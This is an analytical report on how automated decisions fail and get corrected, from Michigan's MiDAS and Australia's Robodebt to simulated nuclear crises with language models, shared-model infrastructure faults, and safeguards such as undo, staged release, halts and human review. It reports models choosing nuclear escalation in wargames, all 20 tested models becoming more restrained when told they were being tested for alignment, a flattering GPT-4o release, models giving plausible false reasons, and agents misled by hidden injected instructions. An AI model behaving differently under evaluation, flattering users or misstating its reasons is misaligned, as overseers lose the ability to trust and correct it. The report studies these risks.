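Faulty systems in Michigan and Australia show how correction can fail even when there is plenty of time. Officials had years to stop them, compared with the 45 minutes Knight Capital had to stop its faulty program. The people affected had a formal right of appeal, but most of the wrong decisions stood until the government reversed them in bulk. Each system applied one faulty procedure to a very large number of people, though neither was an AI model of the kind that organisations now share.

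### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' records and sent claimants questions when the two didn't match. It could treat a missing answer as fraud. It also reviewed old claims, some from as early as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, so people might have to account for wages they had earned six years earlier.

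The Michigan League for Public Policy says that the notices gave no reason for the finding, and that some people learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. Penalties could reach 400%, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 might owe $5,000.

The automated findings ended in August 2015. The agency's first review covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud. A random sample of 20 of these cases would have contained about 19 mistakes on average, so a small check in the first month could have exposed the problem.

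After Congressman Sander Levin raised concerns, the agency also reviewed cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reversed about 44% of those it had examined, according to FOX 17's *Michigan reviews, overturns more unemployment fraud cases* (2017). That is much lower than 93%, but still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, which could explain some of the difference.

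The agency finished its review in August 2017. Michigan Public (2017) reports that the agency reviewed more than 62,000 cases that people had not appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them. If the agency had treated the lack of an appeal as agreement, it would have counted those 44,000 decisions as correct.

Most of these people had not yet paid anything, so reversal cancelled the agency's demand for money. In the first review, the agency owed refunds to 2,571 people, who received an average of about $2,100. In the second, it owed a refund in 13% of the reversed cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency put total refunds at $20.8 million, and people who had paid early may have waited more than three years for theirs.

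A refund in 2017 came too late to cover rent that someone had missed in 2014. The state had also brought criminal charges against some of the people it accused, and it dropped 186 of those cases only in July 2017. Claimants had begun a class action for damages in 2015. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that the Michigan Supreme Court ruled only in July 2022, by four votes to three, that about 40,000 workers could seek damages. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

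The agency also had a financial reason not to examine its penalties too closely. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Growth that large should have led someone to ask where the penalties were coming from, though it does not prove that money influenced anyone's decisions.

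### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It checked for benefit overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their tax records, which usually covered a longer period. To make the two comparable, it spread the taxed income evenly over that period.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The tax record shows A$13,000. Averaging spreads this over the year's 26 fortnights at A$500 each, so the student seems to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the supposed overpayment is A$3,250, and the scheme's 10% "recovery fee" would bring the debt to A$3,575. Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned the same every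 fortnight, so the error fell on people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits.

Before Robodebt, officials also used tax records to look for overpayments, but staff picked out the cases most likely to involve one and often checked with the employer. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves, and the department raised a debt if they did not reply or could not explain the difference. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, from a Senate inquiry, says the department sent about 20,000 letters a week between November 2016 and March 2017.

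The Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Nearly nine in ten of the people it pursued lost money, some of it taken directly from their benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

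### The rulings that changed nothing

Government lawyers had warned in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The Royal Commission into Robodebt later found that the proposal put to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, often won. Kyrou (2024), drawing on the Royal Commission's report in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that the tribunal's first level questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted averaging in about 114. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney held that averaging itself was unlawful.

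The department decided it had no grounds to challenge Carney's ruling, but it kept using averaging for everyone else. It defended this by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so the next person to appeal could not cite the ruling, and the department did not mention it to the tribunal in later cases. In May 2018 someone in the department advised against challenging another decision because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The official in charge of internal reviews told the Royal Commission she had never read the 2017 ruling, as The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports.

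The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's ruling. In 2020 it decided to cancel every debt that relied even partly on averaging.

### What the settlements could pay for

Refunds returned the money the government had taken. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had ignored the risk. Lawyers used the documents to reopen the case, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Justice Beach approved the agreement in June 2026. He thought the case against the government was strong, but because the parties settled, no court had to decide whether officials had deliberately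 or recklessly abused their powers.

The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion. That includes all A$1.76 billion of unlawful debts, of which the government had collected only A$751 million. So about A$1 billion of the redress consists of demands that the government withdrew.

Most of the new money compensates people for effects that a refund could not reverse. People who had repaid a false debt can usually take A$1,750 without proving further loss. Others can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the administrator expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028. Someone who repaid a false debt in 2016 could therefore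 wait 12 years for full compensation.

Payment cannot undo some losses. BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the inquiry found at least three known suicides had resulted from the scheme and was confident there had been other such tragedies. The 2025 settlement lets some bereaved relatives claim for their own psychiatric illness. In Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*, a mother says that after she asked her daughter's father for financial help with her debt, he went to court and won shared custody. Cancelling the debt would not reverse the custody order.

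Many people will receive nothing from the new settlement because they did not register, a step the 2021 settlement had not required. By March 2026 about 116,000 people had registered, roughly a third of those in the class action. Beach suggests that some of the others may struggle with any kind of bureaucracy.

### Where the right of appeal failed

An appeal can correct a decision only if the person knows about it, can answer the evidence and reaches someone with the authority to change it. In Michigan, people often did not know they had been accused, and those who did receive a notice did not know what evidence they had to answer.

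In Australia most people knew about the debt because the department was asking them to explain it, but they had to produce evidence of old earnings that the department could have requested from employers. Even when someone did so and won, the tribunal could set aside only that person's debt. The department could have stopped the whole scheme but did not.

The capacity to hear appeals seems to have mattered less, mainly because so few people appealed. There were about 545 Australian decisions on averaging, or one for every 800 of the 433,000 people with a debt. If a tenth of those people had appealed, the tribunal would have needed to decide about 80 times as many cases. Even if everyone had known how to appeal, the appeal system probably could not have corrected the scheme one debt at a time.

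Michigan's agency said in 2017 that it would keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a similar rule for disputed debts. Such a rule allows a decision to be reversed before money is collected, but only for people who dispute the decision. The rule would not have helped in the 44,000 Michigan cases in which nobody appealed.

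Kyrou, then the tribunal's president, is confident that a new law would have made the problem public by March 2017. The law requires the tribunal's replacement to publish important decisions and to tell ministers about recurring faults. He accepts that a department could still avoid a damaging ruling by settling the case, though the tribunal could warn ministers anyway. Publication would have helped with Robodebt, because the department relied on the earlier rulings staying private. But ministers might not have acted on a warning. The Royal Commission found that by early 2017 the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were already apparent, and that the minister responsible had used the media to discourage criticism of it.

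### One error and one correction

Using a single system spread the same error to hundreds of thousands of people. If individual officers had made these decisions, some would have noticed that a student's summer wages didn't show what the student earned during the rest of the year. The tribunal's members disagreed about averaging, which protected some of the people who appealed.

Because the single system had only one method to find fault with, officials could also correct its results in bulk. When the government finally gave up averaging, one decision covered every debt that relied on the method, so there was no need to wait for 433,000 appeals. Michigan's review likewise covered people who had never complained.

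But only the money was easy to correct in bulk. The settlement allows up to A$60 million for administration, largely because someone has to assess what each person lost. Central control also let a few officials keep the error going, and an office that disagreed with averaging could not have stopped using it on its own.

### What carries over to AI models

Both systems followed fixed rules, which made the affected decisions easier to find than they might be with an AI model. Officials could search for debts that relied on averaging. With a model that weighs hundreds of details, there may be nothing similar to search for. Suppose the model wrongly counts gaps in employment against people who claim benefits. This fault might have decided some refusals but not others, and the agency would have to rerun each case without it to find out which.

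An AI model's method may also be harder to challenge as a whole. Carney could reject averaging in general because anyone can state the rule in a sentence. If a model's errors look different from case to case, an agency can treat each successful appeal as a one-off, and may sincerely believe that it is. A language model could at least give written reasons for every decision, which Michigan's notices did not. But if the model gave plausible reasons that were not the real basis for its decision, people would use their appeals to argue against the wrong reasons.

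The Australian government resisted correcting Robodebt for reasons that had little to do with technology. It had expected its wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and admitting the error meant giving up the savings and explaining why it had ignored legal advice. A more accurate model would have produced fewer false debts, but officials would have had similar reasons to defend them.

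Decisions would be harder to undo if agencies in many countries shared one faulty model than they were in Michigan or Australia. One government could end Robodebt and cancel the debts it had raised. The developer of a shared model might fix it for every agency, but a ruling against one agency would not oblige the others to reopen their past decisions.

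## Whether the pattern could reach catastrophic scale

Robodebt made false claims against hundreds of thousands of people, but Australia's hospitals, banks and power stations kept running. For wrong decisions to cause a catastrophe, each would usually have to matter much more than a debt claim, like a decision to move troops or disconnect a power station. The errors would also have to spread across several essential services, unless a single decision, such as launching a nuclear strike, did enough damage alone. The people in charge would then have to fail both to stop the harm and to recover from it.

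*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population over a wide area but still allows recovery, and as existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Recovery here means that society recovers, even if some of the harm is permanent. The 1918 flu pandemic, one of its examples, killed 50 to 100 million people, but the societies it struck recovered.

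Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never rebuild, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They calculate the risk of reaching one of these through a catastrophe as

p × (1 − Q)

where p is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if it happens. If p were 1% and Q were 95%, the risk would be 0.05%. Those numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki estimate neither quantity. They add a separate term for permanent outcomes that arrive without a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human influence.

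Several safeguards provide less protection than they seem to if one event, such as a communications failure, can disable them all. Similarly, applying to several lenders helps little if they all use the same model.

### A military crisis with similar models on both sides

In a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, staff on each side might ask a language model what the other side's troop movements mean and how to respond. If the two models were trained on much the same text, both could misclassify defensive movements as preparations to attack. Each might then recommend a show of force, which the other side's model would treat as confirmation, while the leaders had minutes to decide.

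| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides use language models for advice | Partly observed | Models are entering defence work, but their influence in a crisis is unknown |
| The models recommend escalation | Simulated | Rates vary greatly with the rules of the exercise |
| The two sides' models make the same mistake | Simulated, with mixed results | Models agree in some experiments and differ in others |
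| Leaders follow the advice without checking it | Assumed | The experiments below had no human leaders |
| Neither side corrects the mistake in time | Simulated | Models played the leaders |
| Society never recovers from the war | Assumed | The experiments end with the decision or the game |

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements cover the final decision but not the advice behind it, so a leader could personally order a strike because a model had wrongly assessed the other side's intentions.

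In 2024, Rivera and colleagues studied this risk by having five models, including GPT-4, run simulated nations. All five escalated, although violent and nuclear actions were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Those models are out of date, but several experiments from 2026 use newer ones.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear strikes occurred in 95% of the games. When one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

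Each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The game between two copies of Claude ended in seven turns, and one copy chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on turn 5. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts. Games between different models in that scenario escalated much further. Sharing a model may make a crisis safer or more dangerous, depending on how aggressive the model is. But one game per model is too few to establish this, and the two pairs played different scenarios.

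GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. On that scale, nuclear signalling starts at 125 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. This is only indirect evidence about leaders with minutes to decide, because Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time for thinking, and the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

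Payne also programmed the simulation to occasionally replace a player's action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. These accidents happened in 86% of the games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both times by escalating an extreme choice GPT-5.2 had already made. The games show how an error could become irreversible before anyone explained it, but not how often that would happen, because Payne set the accident rate.

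Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

These results give some reason to doubt that both sides would receive the same bad advice. The models differed most on escalation, where 27 of the 28 pairs of models chose the options at significantly different rates. A single model's answers also often varied between runs, so even two states using the same model might get different advice. All five answers from a model matched on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

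However, Jensen and colleagues compared how often the models chose each option, not whether they chose it in the same scenarios. GLM chose a nuclear threat or strike in 23% of its escalation answers and ERNIE in 8%. ERNIE could still have made that choice only in scenarios where GLM did too. The researchers have released the models' answers, so someone could check for this overlap.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found more agreement between different companies' models. Nine models each advised on the last move of a game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. Five of them, each from a different company, launched in at least 68% of runs in every condition, even when their side was already winning.

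Language strongly affected some of the other models. In the scenario where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when an English prompt told it to reason in English, and in 37% when the prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Two states could therefore get different advice from one model because their staff work in different languages. Touchent deliberately left moral considerations out of the prompt and presented the task as a board game that the leadership expected to win, so the high launch rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

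All three experiments tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions. In Payne's games, it rarely used nuclear weapons when there was no deadline but always used them when there was one. The rules of the exercise seem to matter at least as much as the model, so none of these rates can predict what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

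Different models can also react in the same way to a detail of the wording. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) collected 12,800 judgments from 20 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Telling the models in one added sentence that they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing.

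If military staff tested a model in that way before adopting it, they might conclude that it was more restrained than it would be in use. Chupilkin tried only one sentence, which was unusually direct, and described each war using only five factors, such as economic cost, each rated either low or high.

None of these experiments included a human leader who read the advice and decided whether to follow it. The scenario depends heavily on that decision, and less on the states sharing a model than it first appears, because bad advice to one state could be enough to start a war. Still, if the other state relies on a different model or on experienced staff, it has a better chance of recognising the mistake and waiting.

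### One fault across power, payments and logistics

Suppose a power company uses a model to balance its grid, banks use the same model to screen payments, and delivery firms use it to plan routes. After an update, the model handles very cold weather badly, and on the first freezing day it makes serious mistakes in all three services.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a common fault, which disrupts several services directly, from a cascade, in which the failure of one service disrupts another. Payments wrongly blocked by the model are part of the common fault. If shops cannot take payments because the power is off, that is a cascade, and it would happen even if the banks' model worked perfectly. Using different models would therefore protect against the common fault but not against this cascade.

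| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three services rely on one model for important decisions | Assumed | The surveys of shared providers cover finance, not power or logistics |
| The model acts alone, or staff accept its output unchecked | Mostly assumed | Only 2% of respondents in the UK financial survey had given any agent broad autonomy |
| One fault disrupts many organisations at once | Observed with ordinary software | The CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million computers |
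| Failures spread from one service to another | Simulated | Mathematical models of connected networks show how this can happen |
| Engineers cannot repair the damage in time | Observed on a smaller scale | Many crashed computers could not download CrowdStrike's corrected file |
| Essential services never recover | Assumed | CrowdStrike's customers had almost fully recovered within ten days |

The simulations of spreading failures include work from 2010 by Buldyrev and colleagues. Sienicki and Sienicki summarise it as showing that connected networks can be more vulnerable together than each would be alone. They caution that applying this finding to a real power grid requires evidence about what depends on what and which protections are already in place.

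A cascade can also slow recovery. Suppose engineers need two days to restore power, banks need one day to restart payments, and fuel companies need one day to resume deliveries. If everyone can work at once, all three services return in two days. If the banks have to wait for power and the fuel companies have to wait for payments, recovery takes four days, even though no single repair is harder. An ambulance service with three days of fuel would keep running in the first case but run out in the second.

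Organising the repairs may be difficult too. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society can keep its equipment and expertise but lose the ability to get them where they are needed. Engineers who depend on the failed network for instructions may not know which power station to repair first.

Even a long failure may not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a lack of recovery by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims the failure is permanent would have to explain why survivors could not rebuild with their remaining knowledge and equipment. This scenario fits the pattern of dependence on a shared model more closely than the military one does, but the evidence supports concern about severe disruption much more strongly than concern about permanent collapse.

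### Whether institutions would have time to respond

People who worry about catastrophe doubt that institutions can rely on learning from accidents. After the Flash Crash, regulators could introduce trading pauses across all US markets because the markets had survived. Grey and Segerie argue that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe in this way, so prevention has to come first. Some researchers therefore prioritize preventing even very unlikely catastrophes, alongside dealing with present harms.

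A similar argument applies to smaller harms that nobody can reverse. Suppose a widely used model invents an accusation of fraud against someone, and hundreds of employers read it. A court can order a correction, but it cannot make every employer forget the accusation, and it cannot identify every job the person lost because of it.

Regulators could set a threshold in advance, restricting a system before release if its errors could cause damage that nobody can repair, undermine trust across many later decisions, and spread faster than any authority could correct them. Audits and fines after such a harm might prevent the next case but would come too late for the first. But regulators may not know whether a harm meets these conditions until it has happened. Restrictions could also cause harm, for example by blocking a tool that helps prevent power cuts.

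The sceptical case starts from how slowly organisations adopt new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took time to spread. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. In safety-critical fields, they argue, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulations limit how fast it is adopted. If so, people should have time to find many faults while the stakes are still low. For catastrophic risks, *AI as Normal Technology* favours resilience, which means preparing society to absorb failures and recover from them.

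This is a strong objection to the infrastructure scenario, which could happen only if several cautious industries handed important decisions to one model and then lost every other way of making them. The recovery from the CrowdStrike failure also shows that organisations can repair a very large number of systems within days, even when many repairs need a technician.

Adoption in 2026 supports only part of the sceptical case. In the UK financial survey, generative AI made up more than half of reported systems less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, which is faster than a lag of decades suggests. But most of the firms' agents only recommended actions, so firms have been much slower to give AI the authority to act than to use it for advice.

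Sceptics could reply that these firms are still at the stage of early adoption, which Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* separate from a later stage of adaptation. Finance may also be a poor guide to power grids and armed forces. Jensen and colleagues observe that language models are already entering defence work, which weakens this reply but does not show that commanders rely on them.

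Resilience also takes time to build. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy developed ways to manage their dangers, which is a good reason to be cautious about predictions of disaster. They add that institutions can improve and still fall behind if the technology changes faster than they do.

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers could investigate, such as how often people under time pressure overrule a model when it is wrong. If officers accept almost everything the model recommends, a state could keep its promise of human control while the model in effect makes the decisions. Researchers could also investigate whether fallbacks still work when everyone needs them on the same day.

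The two sides also differ on whether smaller failures will give enough warning. The CrowdStrike and GPT-4o failures revealed weaknesses without causing a catastrophe, as sceptics would expect. But a warning does not guarantee a response. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and let the tests continue. Even if the two sides agreed on these facts, they might still disagree about how much to spend on preventing a very unlikely disaster that would leave nobody able to learn from it.

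## What has been shown to keep automated decisions reversible

*AI as Normal Technology* recommends preparing to absorb failures, which requires measures such as backups, delays and trained staff. Some measures stop a wrong decision before it takes effect, which is the only protection when the result cannot be undone. Others help people repair the damage afterwards. Most of the evidence concerns one organisation dealing with one fault, but a measure that works well then can still fail when many organisations need it on the same day.

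### Saved copies and undo

The simplest measure is to save a copy of whatever a system is about to change. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by making a mistaken edit to a text file, sometimes letting a second writer change the file afterwards, and then trying to undo the mistake with one of three methods. The first restored the whole saved copy. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the mistake. The third, a merge, compared the saved copy, the mistaken version and the current version, and tried to remove only the mistaken edit.

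| After the mistake | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Mistake removed, later work erased | Left for a person to resolve | Mistake removed, later work kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Mistake removed, later work erased | Left for a person to resolve | Left for a person to resolve |

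Each test gave the same result on all four versions of the file. Restoring the whole copy therefore erased the second writer's work in all eight cases where there was any.

A similar test on a database shows how easily an operator could miss such a loss. A tool created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table. The database then matched its original state, so a check comparing the two would have passed even though the new row was lost.

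Git, the version-control program, did worse in one test, in which a colleague made a commit (a saved version of the project) after a mistaken one. The usual undo command moves the project's history back one step, so it removed the colleague's commit and left the mistaken one in place, though the colleague's file survived on disk. In another test, the command restored the project's files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled this kind of commit restorable, and now say the label needs a condition.

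Saving the right information can also make an action easier to undo than its label suggests. The tool for updating a database committed each change before it returned a result, so the database's rollback command could not undo the change. But the researchers could still restore the earlier values if they had saved them and nobody had changed the same row in the meantime.

Even the effects of closing a browser tab depended on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. It did not restore unsaved text in an editor with formatting in any of the three browsers.

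Because the results differ this much and the reviewer's ratings matched only about half of the draft labels checked, an operator would learn more by making a few harmless changes on its own systems and trying to undo them than by relying on the labels. The recovery tests covered only a small number of cases, which the researchers chose and ran on local machines, and each later edit was complete before the undo began. The tests therefore show ways recovery can fail, but not how often it does.

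They also suggest that a saved copy becomes less useful as people build on the mistake. Suppose a shared model corrupts 10,000 customer records at each of 100 lenders, and software can repair any record that nobody has changed since. If staff have changed 2% of the records after a day, each lender has to sort out 200 by hand, and if they have changed 40% after a month, that rises to 4,000. The lenders could all run the automatic repair at once, because each holds its own copies, but they might then compete for the same specialists to fix the remaining records. Storing the copies is usually cheap by comparison, although each copy of personal data can also leak.

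### Delays and staged release

Delaying an action gives people more time to cancel it before it takes effect, while there is still nothing to restore. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They have to tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or late fees.

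If 5 payments in 1,000 are wrong and people notice half of such errors within a day, holding every payment for a day would delay 995 correct payments to catch two or three mistakes. Some of those delays would do lasting harm, as HSBC's refusal did when Ms B could not complete her property purchase. Banks therefore hold only the payments that look suspicious, so the protection depends on how they identify those payments. If many banks use the same fraud model and it wrongly classifies a certain kind of payment as safe, none of them will hold it.

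Staged release applies the same idea to software. A company sends a new version to a few users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to only 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, repairs would have taken, by a rough estimate, 21,000 hours instead of 2.1 million. This assumes the first stage lasted at least 78 minutes, the time CrowdStrike took to withdraw the file. After the failure, the company adopted staged release for these updates.

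That calculation uses one incident in which the fault was obvious, and it is not a controlled comparison. A model that gives wrong answers may show no sign of trouble during the first stage. Suppose the new version goes wrong in one case in 10,000, and the first group handles n cases a day for d days. The chance that the group meets the fault at all is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(nd)

If a fault affects one case in 10,000, a trial handling 1,000 cases a day has about a 10% chance of encountering it after one day and 95% after 30. Someone would still have to recognise the answer as wrong. OpenAI tested its flattering version of GPT-4o on some users before release, and they seemed to like it. A trial lasting all summer could also miss a fault that appears only in freezing weather.

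Staged release is one of the few measures that directly address dependence on a shared model, because for a while only some users have the new version. Users still on the old version can serve as a fallback if the new one fails, though they also wait longer for any fixes.

### Automatic halts

An automatic halt stops a system when a measurement crosses a limit, even if nobody has found the cause. Stock exchanges have used such halts the longest, and US regulators introduced pauses for individual shares after the Flash Crash.

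Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied these pauses using order records from Nasdaq. The pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped prices reflect new information. But volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose afterwards, so the pauses did not calm the market. Traders also changed their behaviour when they expected a pause.

China's experience in January 2016 shows how this anticipation might make a fall worse. Under a new rule, a 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 and 7 January, the index fell 5%, trading stopped, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of reopening. Anyone who expected the market to close had a reason to sell first. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days and said that such selling had added to the fall. Investors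 had other reasons to sell that week, so the episode does not show how much the rule contributed.

A rush of this kind can happen only if people can see the halt coming and act before it. A bank faces little risk of one when it stops a faulty claims model, but it might start a run if it announces that it will freeze withdrawals after a certain number of errors.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automatic monitoring that can halt an agent or pass the case to a person, with the most monitoring when the stakes are high, the actions are hard to reverse and the agent can choose freely among many tools. Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and if the operator sets the limits badly, it may overwhelm staff with warnings or miss serious failures.

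Waghmare and Sufi measured part of this trade-off by checking where different rules would have paused an agent for approval in 2,158 recorded runs. In some runs, an attacker had hidden instructions in material that the agent read. Requiring approval before any change to data would have caught 18 of the 29 harmful actions they could identify. Also requiring approval before the agent sent anything to an unapproved destination after reading data would have caught all 29, but only if visiting a web page counted as a possible way to leak information. All 11 additional catches depended on that.

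The stricter rule added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 ordinary runs, but both rules triggered requests often, about 1.6 per run. Only about 15% of the ordinary runs that succeeded would have finished without an interruption. The runs were recordings, so they cannot show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions or approved them out of habit. Another 18 runs in which the attack succeeded were not counted because the attack could not be linked to a particular action.

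When many systems share a model, a monitor that runs on the same model may miss the model's errors. Simple limits on the number of actions have an advantage here because counting does not require judging whether an action is correct. A limit of 100 trades for each of Knight Capital's 212 customer orders would have stopped its router after at most 21,200 trades, or about 14 seconds at its average rate. The same limit might also have interrupted an unusually large but genuine order.

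Halting a model stops it from doing further harm, but its earlier decisions stay in place and something else has to take over its work. When one lender halts its model, applicants can go to another lender, but if 100 lenders halt the same model together, applicants have to wait until staff or other models can take over. Waiting is safer for a mortgage decision due next month than for an ambulance service.

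### Human review

Many organisations plan to have a person check automated decisions for mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes four conditions for effective review from research by Sterz and colleagues: reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, real freedom to override it, and the intention to protect the people it affects. The EDPS adds that reviewers also need enough time.

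An organisation can formally meet some of these conditions without meeting them in practice. In Poland, job centre advisers could change the category an algorithm gave to an unemployed person, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair than from one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests first.

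Reviewers with the right skills and intentions can still follow a wrong answer. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experience did not prevent this. Explanations may not help either. In an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

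Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That rate alone is not enough to tell whether officers rarely thought for themselves, because they would also agree with the system in 95% of cases if it were right 95% of the time and they corrected every mistake. A better measure is how often reviewers agree with the system when it is wrong.

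Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a bag so supervisors can measure how often screeners miss it. A lender could likewise mix some deliberately wrong refusals into its reviewers' work, without sending them to customers. If reviewers caught only 30 out of 100, the lender should not count on review to catch most real errors.

The EDPS suggests that reviewers could record their own judgment before seeing the system's, or that two people could assess each case separately. Both take more time. A person who spends five minutes on each case can review about 90 in a working day, so one reviewer would need about 1,100 working days to review 100,000 wrongly held payments. If 100 banks had the same fault, each would find it hard to hire temporary reviewers because the other banks would want them too.

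Organisations with too many decisions to review individually often check a sample. The EDPS warns that this finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and people whose cases are not in the sample may get no correction. How much this delay matters depends on the undo window. A weekly sample is too slow for a payment that becomes final in an hour. It could work well for a benefit debt that the agency will not collect for three months, especially if finding one error leads the agency to search for others like it.

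The EU's AI Act will make some of these conditions a legal duty for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people who oversee a system must be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. These powers are useful, but a reversal can still come too late to help, as when a lender reverses a loan refusal after the applicant has lost the house.

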